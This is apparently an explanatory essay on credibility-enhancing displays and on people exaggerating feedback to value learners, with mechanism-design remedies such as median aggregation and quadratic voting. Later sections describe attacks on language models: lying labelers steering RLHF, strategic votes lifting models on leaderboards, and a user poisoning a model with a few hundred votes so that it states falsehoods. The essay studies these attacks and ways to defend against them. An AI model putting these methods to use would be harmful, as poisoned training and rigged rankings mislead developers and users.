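Kraft-Todd and colleagues therefore ran experiments online, where every participant read the same kind of appeal. In one experiment, 200 people rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, how likely they would be to install panels. The average was 5.06 when the organizer had installed them and 3.97 when the organizer had not. Statistically, participants' impressions of what the organizer really believed accounted for almost all of the difference.

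The next experiment, with 399 people, tested this more directly. Participants learned whether the organizer had installed panels and what someone had overheard the organizer say in confidence about whether solar power was worthwhile. They gave an average rating of 4.89 to an organizer who hadn't installed panels but privately believed in them, compared with 2.46 for one who had installed them but privately thought they were no good.

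Once participants knew what the organizer believed, the panels made little difference. Across the experiment, having installed them raised the average from 3.60 to 4.00. This also counts against the explanation that people simply dislike hypocrites, since the believer without panels was the one who failed to follow his own advice.

In a further experiment with 1,206 people, the researchers tested four other unusual habits instead of solar panels, including buying only used goods and replacing grass lawns. Organizers who followed their own advice were again more persuasive, but the effect was less than half as large as in the 200-person experiment. All of these experiments measured what people said they would do, so the only evidence for the size of the effect on real behavior comes from the 56 towns.

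More extreme displays won't necessarily persuade more people. *Credibility, communication, and climate change* (Sparkman and Attari, 2020) discusses the risk that people will resent climate advocates as do-gooders, as well as the better-known risk that advocates' lifestyles will contradict their message.

### When the act is cheaper than it looks

A credibility-enhancing display (CRED) is convincing only if a nonbeliever would have avoided the act, and the audience often can't check this. Someone who eats a mushroom to prove it's safe might have taken an antidote. A public fast is less convincing if the person was trying to lose weight anyway.

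Suppose half of all solar organizers believe in the panels. Believers install them 60% of the time and doubters 10%, because a doubter expects to lose money. A resident who sees panels on an organizer's roof should then be 86% sure that the organizer is a believer. Now suppose the installation company quietly gives organizers a large discount, so that doubters install panels half the time. The correct probability falls to 55%, but a resident who doesn't know about the discount will still be 86% sure.

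The hidden benefit may also be social. Carattini and colleagues (2022) advertised a scheme for sharing solar power between households and found that interest rose by up to 30% when the ads mentioned "green reports" that would make participation visible. Some participants in such schemes may therefore join partly to improve their reputation.

How strongly an act indicates belief depends on what it would have cost that particular person if they had not believed. That cost depends on discounts, side benefits and personal tastes as well as the advertised price. If doubters in the same position did the same thing, the act reveals little about belief.

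The opposite mistake is to treat a missing display as a sign of disbelief. An organizer with a shady roof can't install panels, however much he believes in them. The effect that Kraft-Todd and colleagues estimated from roofs comes from organizers like this. If residents were judging belief, some of them apparently inferred disbelief from missing panels when the cause was shade.

### When the believer is wrong

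An honest CRED can still mislead, because it is evidence of what someone believes, not of what is true. The mushroom eater may sincerely believe the mushroom is safe and still die from eating it. Martyrdom is about as strong a display of belief as possible, but people have died for beliefs that contradict each other, so many of them must have been mistaken.

A person's sincere belief is evidence that something is true only if they would have been less likely to believe it had it been false. Suppose a mushroom is equally likely to be safe or poisonous. A forager who has watched people eat it for years would have a 90% chance of believing it was safe if it was, and a 5% chance if it wasn't. If she eats it and convinces onlookers that she believes it is safe, they should be about 95% sure that it is. But if a man gives away his house because he expects the world to end in a hundred years, and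 he would have expected this whether or not it was true, his sincerity shouldn't change anyone's estimate of whether it will.

People don't seem to make this distinction reliably. Grimes (2023) found in a master's thesis, *Exposure to Credibility-Enhancing Displays Predicts Adoption of Conspiracy Beliefs*, that exposure to these displays was the strongest predictor of belief in conspiracies among 1,024 Americans. This is only a correlation, and people who already believe in a conspiracy probably spend more time with others who do. Still, it is what we would expect from Henrich's model, because learners in the model never check the belief against the world.

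A judge should ask how the person making the display would know whether the belief is true. If they learned it from someone else, the judge should ask the same question about that person. A hundred people who fast because one preacher persuaded them provide little more evidence about the preacher's claims than the preacher alone, although they may look like a hundred separate witnesses.

### When the display attracts followers

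People who gain from being believed can most easily exploit credibility-enhancing displays (CREDs). A leader who takes a vow of poverty gives up comforts that a nonbeliever would want to keep, but the vow may also bring the leader obedience, status or donations.

Suppose a nonbeliever would lose 50 units of well-being by taking the vow and gain 1 for each follower it attracts. Faking belief would leave a leader 30 units worse off if the vow attracted 20 followers, but 150 better off if it attracted 200. So the same vow can be good evidence of belief from an obscure monk and poor evidence from someone with a large audience, who might be sincere but would have taken the vow even without believing.

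In computer simulations that extend Henrich's model to groups that people can join and leave, costly groups most often lasted when their demands were high and their leader was both charismatic and consistent. A cynical leader who understood this would have good reason to appear consistent.

Knowing who makes the sacrifices helps in judging a display of belief. If followers hand over their savings while the leader lives well, the donations show that the followers believe, but they are almost no evidence of what the leader believes. Even when the leader makes sacrifices, an observer should ask whether the leader would keep making them if they stopped attracting followers.

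A leader sometimes gives evidence of sincerity by keeping the vow in private or after most of the followers have left, or by admitting that a prophecy failed. *Strategic Communication and the Underuse of Incentive-Based Credibility*, the registration for an experiment, similarly argues in its abstract that a message is especially credible when it would influence the receiver in a way that goes against the sender's interests. The experiment is designed to test whether people give such messages enough weight.

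Leaders can also stage private evidence once they know that people look for it. The participants in the solar experiment trusted the overheard remark because the organizer didn't know anyone was listening. A politician whose private doubts keep reaching the newspapers deserves less trust, because he may expect them to be reported.

Commitment raises a further problem, because someone can believe in a cause today and abandon it next year. Some displays deal with this by making it harder to leave. A gang tattoo may be almost no burden to a loyal member, but it could get him killed if he tried to join a rival gang. It is therefore good evidence that he will stay, but it doesn't show that he still wants to, since a member who had lost all enthusiasm would face the same danger if he left.

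## Testing how far a value learner can be moved by exaggerated feedback

Three people share an office with a heating dial that runs from 0 to 10. They want it at 2, 3 and 4 respectively, and a system sets it to the average of the numbers they report. If everyone is honest, the dial goes to 3. If the third person reports 7, the dial goes to 4, which is what that person wanted. Reporting 7 takes no more effort than reporting 4, whereas the colleague who faked a love of coffee had to walk to the café.

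The other two can exaggerate as well. Once all three have exaggerated as far as is useful to them, they report 0, 0 and 10, and the dial ends up at about 3.3. A value learner that took these reports literally would infer that two people want no heating and one wants as much as possible, when their wishes are at most two steps apart.

A system that used the median would leave the dial at 3 whether the third person reported 4 or 7. That person could move it only by reporting less than 3, which would make the office colder. The median is therefore strategyproof here, meaning nobody can gain by misreporting. But it doesn't account for how strongly people feel. The dial would stay at 3 even if the third person had poor circulation and was miserable at that setting, while the others would hardly notice a change to 4.

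### Averages and medians in the laboratory

Puppe and Rollmann's *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems* (2021) compared the two rules in an experiment with 120 participants. Groups of five divided 100 units of money among three projects, and each participant earned more the closer the result came to an ideal split assigned by the researchers. Under the mean rule, only about 6% of proposals were honest. When participants didn't know one another's ideals, the honest share fell from 21% in the first round to 2% in the fifth, so people learned to exaggerate within a few rounds.

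Honesty was more common under a version of the median, but the rate was only 19%. Many participants could not improve the result for themselves, so they often lost nothing by lying. Groups still did better under the median, averaging about 39 per round in payoffs, compared with 33.

The medians for three projects don't always add up to 100, so the researchers rescaled them, which sometimes made it possible again to gain by lying. One participant's ideal split was 20, 20 and 60. If all five members of the group were honest, the rescaled medians would be 12.5, 12.5 and 75, but this participant could get the ideal split exactly by proposing 35, 35 and 30. Nobody in that position found this proposal, though a program that tried every possible proposal would have.

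People also don't always manipulate when they could. Kube and Puppe (2008), in *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?*, studied elections under the Borda count, in which an option earns a point for every option a voter ranks below it. They found surprisingly little manipulation, but it rose when participants could see how the others had voted.

### How a comparison becomes a strength

Developers train many chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They ask labelers to choose between pairs of answers, fit a reward model that predicts these choices, and then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The usual formula for the choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which is the softmax rule from the coffee example with two options and $\beta$ set to 1:

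$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A} + e^{r_B}}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the rewards of the two answers. A single choice shows only which answer the labeler picked, but the share of times $P$ that they pick $A$ gives the difference in reward:

$$r_A - r_B = \ln\frac{P}{1-P}$$

If a labeler picks short answers over long ones 60% of the time, the difference is about 0.4, and it rises to about 3.9 if the labeler picks them 98% of the time.

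Under the formula, therefore, inconsistent choices indicate a weak preference. This is why nearly everyone's dislike of spelling mistakes looked so strong in Whitfill and Slocum's example, although nobody was exaggerating. It also makes exaggeration easy, because a labeler who mildly prefers short answers can make that preference look almost ten times as strong by hardly ever choosing a long one, with no more effort than answering honestly.

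### One labeler against ten

In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) worked out what labelers could gain from such lies. In their model, every answer has measurable features, and a labeler's reward for an answer is the sum of those features, each multiplied by the weight the labeler gives it. The system estimates each labeler's weights from a fixed set of comparisons, then looks for the behavior with the highest total reward. Labelers can lie by answering the comparisons as if their weights were different.

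Suppose one labeler cares only about accuracy and another only about brevity. A balanced answer scores 0.5 on both, and a long-winded one scores 0.75 on accuracy and 0 on brevity. With honest labels, the balanced answer wins with a total score of 1 to 0.75. If the first labeler pretends to dislike brevity as much as the second likes it, their weights on brevity cancel out, and the long-winded answer wins by 0.75 to 0.5. The first labeler's true reward rises from 0.5 to 0.75, while the second's falls from 0.5 to 0.

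Some RLHF methods are instead designed to maximize the reward of whichever labeler is worst off. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the same lie can work there too. If the first labeler pretends to hate brevity, they seem to get nothing from the balanced answer, so the system shifts its answer in their favor.

A single labeler can do much more damage by inventing a strong preference about a feature that nobody cares about. The following example uses round numbers but has the same structure as their proof:

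| | Accuracy | Humor | Bullet points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Answer B | 0 | 0.1 | 10.1 |

Ten labelers care only about accuracy, with a weight of 0.1 each. An eleventh cares only about humor, with a weight of 1. Answer A gives each of the ten a reward of 1, for a total of 10. Answer B gives the eleventh labeler 0.1 and the others nothing.

Now the eleventh labeler pretends to care only about bullet points, with a weight of 1. The apparent total for answer B is 10.1, so it beats answer A. The true total falls from 10 to 0.1, while the eleventh labeler gains only 0.1. Collecting more comparisons wouldn't help, because the system has correctly learned the weights that the labelers reported. Each honest labeler would choose A over B about 73% of the time, and the eleventh would choose B almost every time.

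This only works if one labeler can claim to care as much as the other ten put together. A system that scaled everyone's weights to the same overall size would still choose answer A, but it would also discard honest differences in how much people care, and the lie about brevity would still succeed.

### What it costs to remove the incentive

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ labelers, any strategyproof method can do up to $k$ times worse than the best possible behavior. They use the Gibbard–Satterthwaite voting theorem, which implies that if voters may rank the options in any order and at least three options can win, the only strategyproof rule that doesn't involve chance lets one particular voter decide.

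Suppose ten labelers each have a different favorite answer, worth 1 to that labeler and almost nothing to the others. They all share a second choice, worth 0.99 to each. If one labeler decides, the total reward is about 1, compared with 9.9 for the shared second choice. Picking that labeler at random doesn't help here, because every favorite is equally unpopular with the rest.

That is the worst case. If labelers mostly agree, letting one of them decide does little harm. But a developer can't rule out the worst case by collecting more data, because the problem would remain even if the system knew everyone's reported weights perfectly.

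### The pessimistic median

Kleine Buening and colleagues avoid the limit by adding an assumption and settling for a method that is approximately strategyproof. The method estimates each labeler's weights with a margin of error, then takes the median weight for each feature across labelers. It is pessimistic because it judges each possible behavior by the least favorable medians within those margins.

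In the earlier example, ten of the eleven labelers give bullet points a weight of zero, so the median is zero whatever the eleventh claims. The median weight on humor is also zero, so the system has no reason to add any, even though one labeler would like some and nobody else would mind.

The added assumption is that the system can set every feature independently, so it can always increase accuracy without using fewer bullet points. (Answers A and B break this assumption because they are the only options and each has a fixed combination of features.) The system then does best by pushing a feature as high as possible if its median weight is positive and as low as possible if it is negative. A labeler who likes a feature can influence only whether the median is positive or negative, and exaggerating does no more to make it positive than answering honestly.

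Puppe and Rollmann's budget shows why independence matters. Proposing 35, 35 and 30 was advantageous because money allocated to one project isn't available for another.

With limited data, the system may also put a weak preference on the wrong side of zero, so labelers can still gain a little by overstating it. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the most that labeler $i$ can gain is

$$C\,\kappa_i \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(k/\delta)}{n}}$$

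where $d$ is the number of features, $n$ is the number of comparisons per labeler and $C$ is a constant. The number $\kappa_i$ is larger if the labeler's comparisons tell the system little about some of the behaviors it could choose. Four times as many comparisons cut this limit in half.

Kleine Buening and colleagues also bound how far the method can fall short of the best behavior. One term in the bound is proportional to $1/\sqrt{k}$ and the other to $k/\sqrt{n}$, where $k$ is the number of labelers and $n$ is the number of comparisons each one provides. A developer who doubles the number of labelers therefore needs four times as many comparisons from each to keep the second term constant.

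The first part assumes that the median of many labelers' weights is close to their average, which is reasonable if opinions are spread evenly around the average but not if they are lopsided. Suppose 60% of labelers give bullet points a weight of 0.1 and 40% give them −1. The median stays at about 0.1 however many labelers there are, so the system uses as many bullet points as it can, even though the average weight is −0.34. Using the median protects against labelers who exaggerate their preferences, but it also overrules a minority whose strong preferences are real.

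### What users do with likes

These proofs show what people could gain by exaggerating, but not how often they do it. Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024) ran the best experiment on how people adapt low-effort feedback, reported in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*. They recruited 750 participants and analyzed data from 657. Each participant listened to songs on a music player for two five-minute sessions and could like, dislike or skip each song.

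The researchers told half the participants that they would get personal recommendations at the end, and the other half that the study was about what the general population likes. Before the second session, they told some participants that the algorithm would give more weight to likes and dislikes, told others that it would give more weight to listening time, and gave the rest no information. In reality, all participants heard songs drawn at random from the same pool.

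Participants who heard that likes and dislikes mattered used them 1.9 times as much as those who heard that listening time mattered. Compared with participants who got no information, the first group gave 2.9 more likes and dislikes on average, and the second gave 3.0 fewer. Participants who expected personal recommendations gave 3.6 more than those who didn't. They also skipped more songs within five seconds and listened to each song for less time.

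Some participants may have done what the instructions seemed to ask for. But that doesn't easily explain why people who were told about listening time gave fewer likes, since their instructions didn't mention likes. If participants were instead trying to influence their recommendations, information about the algorithm should have mattered most to those who expected recommendations from it, but Cen and colleagues found no clear sign of this.

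The extra likes also weren't necessarily exaggerated. The researchers had no separate measure of how much anyone enjoyed a song, so participants may have just shared more of their honest opinions. The experiment is good evidence that feedback depends on what people believe about the learner, but weaker evidence that they overstate their preferences.

The survey after the experiment gives clearer examples of distortion. About 47% of participants described adapting their behavior to influence recommendations on other platforms. This figure is rough because the researchers used ChatGPT to classify the answers, and the question suggested ways to influence recommendations.

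Some of these users were trying to help the algorithm. One participant hated a Blink-182 song but gave it a thumbs-up, hoping to hear more punk. Others were trying to confuse it. To remain unpredictable, one YouTube user clicked "like" on videos they disliked and "dislike" on videos they liked, and sometimes left the room while something was playing. A third participant sometimes withheld a thumbs-up from a song they liked, to avoid a feed full of similar artists.

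The thumbs-up for Blink-182 would mislead a learner trying to predict how much the listener enjoys that song. It would still help one trying to work out what to play next, because the listener did want punk.

Users also give feedback to change what other people see. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata, 2025), 32 of 100 surveyed users of recommendation platforms said they had deliberately interacted with or avoided content for this reason.

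Exaggerated feedback can be beneficial. Fedorova and colleagues model a system that has too little data to detect a minority's tastes, so it recommends popular items to everyone. If enough mainstream users overrate one of the minority's favorites, the system can learn what the minority likes without making anyone else's recommendations worse. If they overrate it too much, though, the system starts to treat them as if they belonged to the minority. A filter that removed all inflated ratings would also remove this benefit.

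### People who rate AI systems

Direct evidence that people exaggerate when they rate AI systems is harder to find. *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models* (2024) reports experiments with practical training setups in which groups could gain by misreporting, and proposes payments as a remedy. But the experiments don't show how many people would misreport.

*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) does something similar with public rankings of language models. On sites such as LMArena, users compare answers from two anonymous models, and the site uses the Bradley–Terry model to turn their votes into a ranking. The paper explains that this amounts to a Borda count, so a vote can help a model that isn't in the comparison. For example, a supporter of model A can help it by voting for a third model over A's closest rival.

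Researchers took more than 100,000 real votes and added simulated strategic ones, up to about a tenth of the total. This raised some models by as many as 20 places. Many models could gain two or three places with less than 2% of the votes. A cheater would need to identify the anonymous models being compared, which the researchers found was often possible. They did not look for evidence that anyone had cheated. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) suggests using rules that are harder to manipulate than the Borda count, such as those that choose an option that would beat every other head to head.

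One person may be enough to change a model's behavior if a developer trains it directly on user feedback. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that an ordinary user could make a language model state falsehoods to everyone with a few hundred prompts and up- or downvotes. The model's score on a test of general ability barely changed. The models tested were small by current standards, and the researchers ran the training themselves, so a company that screens its feedback may be harder to fool.

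Screening for exaggeration is difficult. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) points out that a comparison of two answers usually has no true label, because people can legitimately disagree. A labeler who always picks the answer with bullet points may be lying or may really love them. The labeler's own record may not settle this either. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026) reports that estimates of what an individual values in AI answers did not reproduce well when they were based on only a short history of that person's choices.

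### Tests to run on a learner

Even if a developer can't tell who is exaggerating, they can measure how much exaggeration would achieve. The simplest test uses one simulated rater whose true preferences the developer knows. The developer trains the learner once with honest ratings from this rater and once with inflated ones, and leaves everyone else's ratings unchanged. The rater's gain from exaggerating is

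$$G = J(\text{inflated}) - J(\text{honest})$$

where $J$ is the value of the learner's final behavior according to the rater's true preferences. If $G$ is positive, exaggeration pays. For the heating dial, if the third person loses one point for every step away from 4, $G$ is 1 with the average and 0 with the median. The developer should also record what everyone else loses, since the labeler who faked a love of bullet points gained only 0.1 but cost the others 10.

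Besides exaggerating its true preferences, the simulated rater should pretend to hate what others want, invent preferences about irrelevant features, and switch votes between rival options. Searching over many possible lies is better still, because the most effective one may be as unintuitive as asking for 35, 35 and 30. The search may miss a better lie, so the largest gain it finds is only the least a rater could gain from the best lie. The developer can then repeat the test with several raters who tell the same lie, to see how many it takes to change the learner's behavior.

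The other tests need real people. To test the effect of instructions, the developer shows the same material to randomly chosen groups but tells them different things about which feedback counts, and tells one group nothing. If the learner's estimates of what people want differ between the groups, those estimates partly reflect what people believe about the learner. In the music experiment, a learner that measured strength of feeling by counting likes and dislikes would have estimated that one group felt nearly twice as strongly as another about songs from the same pool.

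The developer can vary the stakes in a similar way, for example by giving people's ratings a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of deciding what they get, and telling them the chance. If ratings become more extreme as the chance rises, people may be exaggerating, but they may also be paying more attention. To tell which, the developer can check how well the ratings given at each chance predict what people later choose when they have to spend some time or money to get it. Ratings given at higher chances should predict those choices better if people are paying more attention, and worse if they are exaggerating.

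Both of these tests should run for several rounds and let people see the results after each one. When reports were averaged, Puppe and Rollmann's participants were about nine times as likely to be honest in the first round as in the fifth, so a single round could make a learner look much safer than it is. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2024) adds that labelers who give feedback repeatedly can misreport now to gain influence later, a strategy that a one-round test can't detect.

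## Designing the procedure so that exaggeration does not pay

The median rule for training chatbots removes most of the incentive to exaggerate by largely ignoring how strongly people feel. Another approach is to make exaggeration burdensome. In the shared office, the third person could ask for 7 on the heating dial without giving anything up. If all three first had to spend a day alone at the temperature they asked for, the third person would have to sit through a day at 7 to pull the average up to 4.

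Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020), in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, study this idea in a setting where one robot serves several people with different wishes and learns those wishes from their actions. The robot then tries to maximize everyone's total reward, while each person wants it to maximize their own.

### How a demonstrator profits

A common kind of inverse reinforcement learning describes each demonstration by its features, such as how long the person spends on each task. The robot learns to behave so that its own features match the average of the demonstrations. With $N$ people,

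$$\mathbb{E}[\phi(\tau_{\text{robot}})] = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \phi(\tau_i)$$

where $\tau_i$ is person $i$'s demonstration and $\phi$ lists its features. Someone who can predict the other demonstrations can work out which one would move the average to their own ideal, $\phi_i^*$:

$$\phi(\tau_i) = N\phi_i^* - \sum_{j \neq i} \phi(\tau_j)$$

The request for 7 on the heating dial fits this formula, since $3 \times 4 - (2 + 3) = 7$. If no possible demonstration has the required features, the person chooses the closest one. Either way, they benefit from exaggerating how much they like something.

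Fickinger and colleagues prove that a computer can find such a demonstration quickly, so a designer can't rely on the problem being too hard to solve. *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* (Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues, 2020), an earlier version of the work, tested a similar attack on a simulated grid of 30 squares. The first of two simulated people liked two features of the squares. That person did best by being honest when the second person liked one of the same features, but did better with a misleading route when the second cared only about a third feature.

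### Living with one's own demonstration

The remedy depends on demonstrations having consequences of their own. Person $i$ then chooses the demonstration that maximizes

$$\beta R_i(\tau_i) + \mathbb{E}\big[R_i(\tau_{\text{robot}})\big]$$

where $R_i$ is the person's true reward and $\beta$ is how much the demonstration matters to them compared with what the robot does later. When $\beta$ is zero, lying is free. As $\beta$ rises, it has what Fickinger and colleagues call a natural cost.

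Suppose the third person in the office loses one point a day for every step the heating is away from 4. If they overstate by three steps, they lose 3 points on the day of the demonstration and gain 1 point on every day that the robot then runs the heating. Lying leaves them 2 points worse off if the robot runs the heating for one day, but 27 points better off if it does so for a month. With three people, the lie breaks even after three days. With thirty people, it would take thirty days, because each person has less influence on the average.

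For a single choice where every reward is a whole number between 0 and $M$, honesty is always best if $\beta$ is greater than $M$. A person who chooses anything but a favorite loses at least $\beta$, and can't gain more than $M$ by influencing the robot. If rewards can be fractions, $\beta$ has to be greater than $M/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the smallest gap between anyone's favorite and their next-best option. For example, if $M$ is 10, someone who values two options at 10 and 9.9 loses very little by demonstrating the wrong one, so $\beta$ would have to be above 100 to guarantee honesty.

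A designer can sometimes raise $\beta$. For example, a chatbot developer could give each rater a personal version that follows that rater's stated preferences for a week before combining everyone's preferences. A rater who pretended to hate short answers would have to put up with a week of long ones.

### A vote the voter has to live with

Suppose three people each spend a week trying one of three layouts for a shared kitchen. The robot then adopts the layout that most of them tried, and picks at random if there is a tie. The first person values the layouts at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1. Of the other two, one tries the second layout and one tries the third.

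| First person's demonstration | Value of their own week | Expected value of the robot's choice | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favorite (honest) | 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| Second choice (a lie) | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.80 |

If only the robot's choice mattered, the person would do better by lying, because helping the second layout win is worth 0.4 and a three-way tie is worth only 0.33 on average, but honesty is better when the person's own week counts equally.

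Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the values of someone's first, second and third choices, which add up to 1. A three-way tie is always worth 1/3. Without a cost, lying pays in this situation if $b > 1/3$. When the demonstration counts equally, it pays only if

$$2b > a + \tfrac{1}{3}$$

Fickinger and colleagues prove that this reduces the share of possible sets of values for which a person gains by lying from 1/3 to 1/9. The share of actual people who would gain could be higher or lower, because some sets of values may be more common than others. Those who still gain are nearly indifferent between their top two options. For example, someone with values of 0.45, 0.44 and 0.11 gets 0.88 by lying and 0.78 by being honest.

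Repeated demonstrations increase how much a person loses by lying. In their July version, Fickinger and colleagues have the robot count whichever option each person demonstrates most often. To mislead the robot, the first person in the kitchen would have to use a layout they like less for at least half of the weeks, losing at least 0.1 each time. Over more than ten weeks, these losses would exceed 0.5, the most that the robot's choice could be worth. But this assumes the robot's choice matters for only one week. If the robot's layout stayed in place for a year, the demonstrations would have to go on about 52 times as long to give the same guarantee.

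### The favorite without the strength

Even honest demonstrations can leave the robot without the information it needs. Suppose one person values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and another values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. Each person demonstrates their favorite, which is worth 0.6 to the two of them combined. The middle option is worth 0.8 combined, but nobody demonstrates it.

The natural cost also can't deter someone who exaggerates how strongly they prefer their true favorite. In the earlier chatbot example, one labeler faked a love of bullet points to beat an answer that ten others wanted. That labeler did prefer the answer with bullet points, because it was slightly funnier, so living with it would have been no punishment. The labeler would give the robot the same demonstration whether that answer was worth 0.1 or 10 to them.

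To learn more, Fickinger and colleagues propose that the robot ask people in turn to choose an action, and carry it out only if that person hasn't chosen it before. Since the robot may stop at any time and people would rather have good things sooner, each person starts with their favorite and works down the list. This reveals their whole ranking, but still not how strongly they prefer one action to another. In the worst case, the best possible total reward exceeds the robot's average result by a factor that grows roughly with the square root of the number of actions.

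The consequences must also come from the right source. In 2016, pranksters on Twitter took less than a day to teach Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from users, to make racist remarks. Fickinger and colleagues argue that this wouldn't have happened if Tay had learned from people's work accounts, where such remarks would have harmed the people who made them. That is plausible, but employees may also hide honest opinions from their employer. It is better if the consequences come from living with the result, as with a kitchen layout, because an audience gives people a reason to show what it likes instead of what they like.

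### Other ways to charge for exaggeration

Designers have several other ways to attach a cost to claims about preferences.

| Design | What a participant gives up | What the receiver learns | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Living with one's own demonstration | The value of a better option | Usually only the favorite | Cheap lies by people who are nearly indifferent |
| Payments for harm to others | Money, if their claim changes the outcome | Strength, measured in money | Unequal wealth, collusion, money that has to leave the group |
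| Quadratic voting | Money or tokens | Strength in money, or relative to the voter's other concerns | Unequal wealth if votes cost money, collusion |
| A few signals each | The chance to signal elsewhere | Where the sender expects a signal to help most | Unequal advice, signals that become an entry requirement |
| Ordeals, such as queues | Time and effort | Who finds the likely benefit worth the trouble | Waste, unequal burdens |

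### Paying for the harm to others

The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism chooses the option with the highest total claimed value and charges each participant for what the others lose because that participant took part. Fickinger and colleagues describe it as one of the standard ways to make honesty worthwhile when people can pay each other.

Suppose a shared robot can either clean the kitchen or water the garden. Ann would pay 8 for a clean kitchen. Ben would pay 5 for a watered garden, and Cam would pay 2. The robot cleans the kitchen, because Ann's 8 is more than Ben and Cam's combined 7. Without Ann, it would have watered the garden, so Ann pays 7, the value Ben and Cam lost.

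Ann would still pay 7 if she claimed 80, so exaggerating gains her nothing. If a clean kitchen were worth only 6 to her, she could win by claiming 8 but would end up 1 worse off. Ben could win by claiming more than 6, but he would then pay 6 for something worth 5 to him. Unlike a demonstration, this procedure gives everyone a reason to state both which option they want and how much they want it.

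However, it measures strength by willingness to pay, so unequal wealth distorts the measurement, as it did the workshop's price. Giving everyone an equal budget of tokens doesn't fully solve this, because tokens that are worth nothing outside the procedure deter exaggeration only if people want to save them for a later decision.

Ann's payment also can't go to the people she harmed. If Ben and Cam shared it, Ben could increase his share by claiming 5.9 instead of 5. The robot would still clean the kitchen, but Ann would pay 7.9. To keep everyone honest, the money has to go somewhere that gives no participant a reason to exaggerate, such as an outside charity. The participants then lose the money even though they have the right outcome.

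Collusion is a bigger problem. Suppose Ben and Cam each claim 20. The robot waters the garden, but neither pays, because the other's claim alone would have beaten Ann's 8. Each person still does best by telling the truth when acting alone, but two people who coordinate their claims can get what they want without paying.

### Making each extra vote more expensive

In quadratic voting, each vote costs more than the last. One vote costs 1, two cost 4 in total, and three cost 9. *A Liquid Perspective on Democratic Choice* (2020) explains that voters may pay in money or in tokens, which the organizer can hand out equally. The paper also gives the usual reason for the rule, that people will pay for extra votes only on the issues they care about more.

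To see why the cost is squared, let $V$ be what winning is worth to a voter and $p$ the chance that one more vote changes the outcome. Buying $v$ votes gains $pVv$ on average and costs $v^2$, so the voter does best with

$$v = \frac{pV}{2}$$

Suppose $n$ votes cost $n^2$ and each vote raises the buyer's chance of winning by $p = 0.1$. Someone who values winning at 100 does best to buy five votes, and someone who values it at 20 does best to buy one, so the number of votes is proportional to the strength of preference. If the second voter also bought five, the extra four votes would gain 8 on average and cost 24.

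This argument treats $p$ as the same for everyone. *Nash Equilibria for Quadratic Voting* (2014) shows that $p$ differs between voters in equilibrium, but also proves that, in the model it studies, quadratic voting comes arbitrarily close to the efficient outcome as the number of voters grows. This result is more reassuring for large elections than for small groups, such as a panel of five.

Wealth distorts the result when votes cost money. In the earlier workshop example, the rich applicant loses half a point of well-being per unit of money spent, and the poor applicant loses two. If winning is worth 100 points to each, the rich applicant buys ten votes and the poor one buys two and a half.

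Giving every voter the same number of tokens removes that advantage, but it also removes some information about how strongly people care. Suppose each voter has 100 tokens to spend on two issues. A voter who cares deeply about both and a voter who hardly cares about either will each spend 50 tokens per issue, which buys about seven votes on each. Their votes show how much each person cares about one issue relative to the other, but not which person cares more overall.

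Voters may also abstain on an issue for strategic reasons. *Fixed-budget and Multiple-issue Quadratic Voting* (2024) describes a nearly indifferent voter who knows that someone else has very strong preferences. Changing the outcome would take too much of the voter's budget, so this voter casts no votes on the issue.

The same paper describes collusion as the most worrying weakness, because the same number of votes takes fewer tokens when several people cast them. Suppose two delegates have 100 tokens each and want to fund different projects. If each spends all 100 on their own project, both projects get 10 votes. If each delegate instead spends 50 tokens on each project, both projects get about 14. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (2025) gives this gain as a factor of $\sqrt{2}$. One person who could secretly split 100 tokens between two accounts would gain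 the same factor, so the system needs a reliable way to check identities.

The two delegates also have a reason to cheat each other. If one keeps the bargain and the other spends everything on their own project, the cheater's project gets about 17 votes. *Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* therefore recommends changing the delegates often, so they can't expect to return each other's favors later.

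According to *Optimization-friendly generic mechanisms without money* (2021), collusion seems unavoidable in voting, even under rules that make honesty best for each voter acting alone. In politics, collusion amounts to forming a party. The paper also warns against judging a voting rule only by how little people could gain from lying. That gain may be tiny because each vote has little effect, in which case honest voters also gain almost nothing from voting. A developer testing a value learner should therefore compare the gain from exaggerating with the gain from giving feedback at all.

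### A few signals for each applicant

The market for new economics professors uses a simpler limit. According to the American Economic Association's *Signaling for Interviews in the Economics Job Market* (2026), each candidate can send a signal of particular interest to at most two employers. The signals are private and cost no money, but a candidate who sends one to a university can't send it to another. *Optimal Signaling Mechanisms for One-round Matching Markets* (2026) attributes the value of signals to their scarcity.

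Rich and poor candidates get the same number of signals, which avoids the most obvious problem with prices. But candidates don't necessarily signal the employer they want most. Suppose a candidate values an interview at university A at 10 and one at university B at 6. A signal would raise the chance of an interview from 80% to 90% at A, and from 10% to 50% at B. The signal is worth 1 at A and 2.4 at B, so the candidate sends it to B.

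The association tells candidates not to signal employers that would probably interview them anyway or already be confident of their interest, according to the Richmond Fed, a regional branch of the US central bank. The bank also reports that signals seem to raise the likelihood of an interview by about 7 percent. Roth, Cawley and colleagues, who served on the committee behind the scheme, found that signals seemed to help at departments ranked similarly to or below those that had offered the candidate interviews without a signal.

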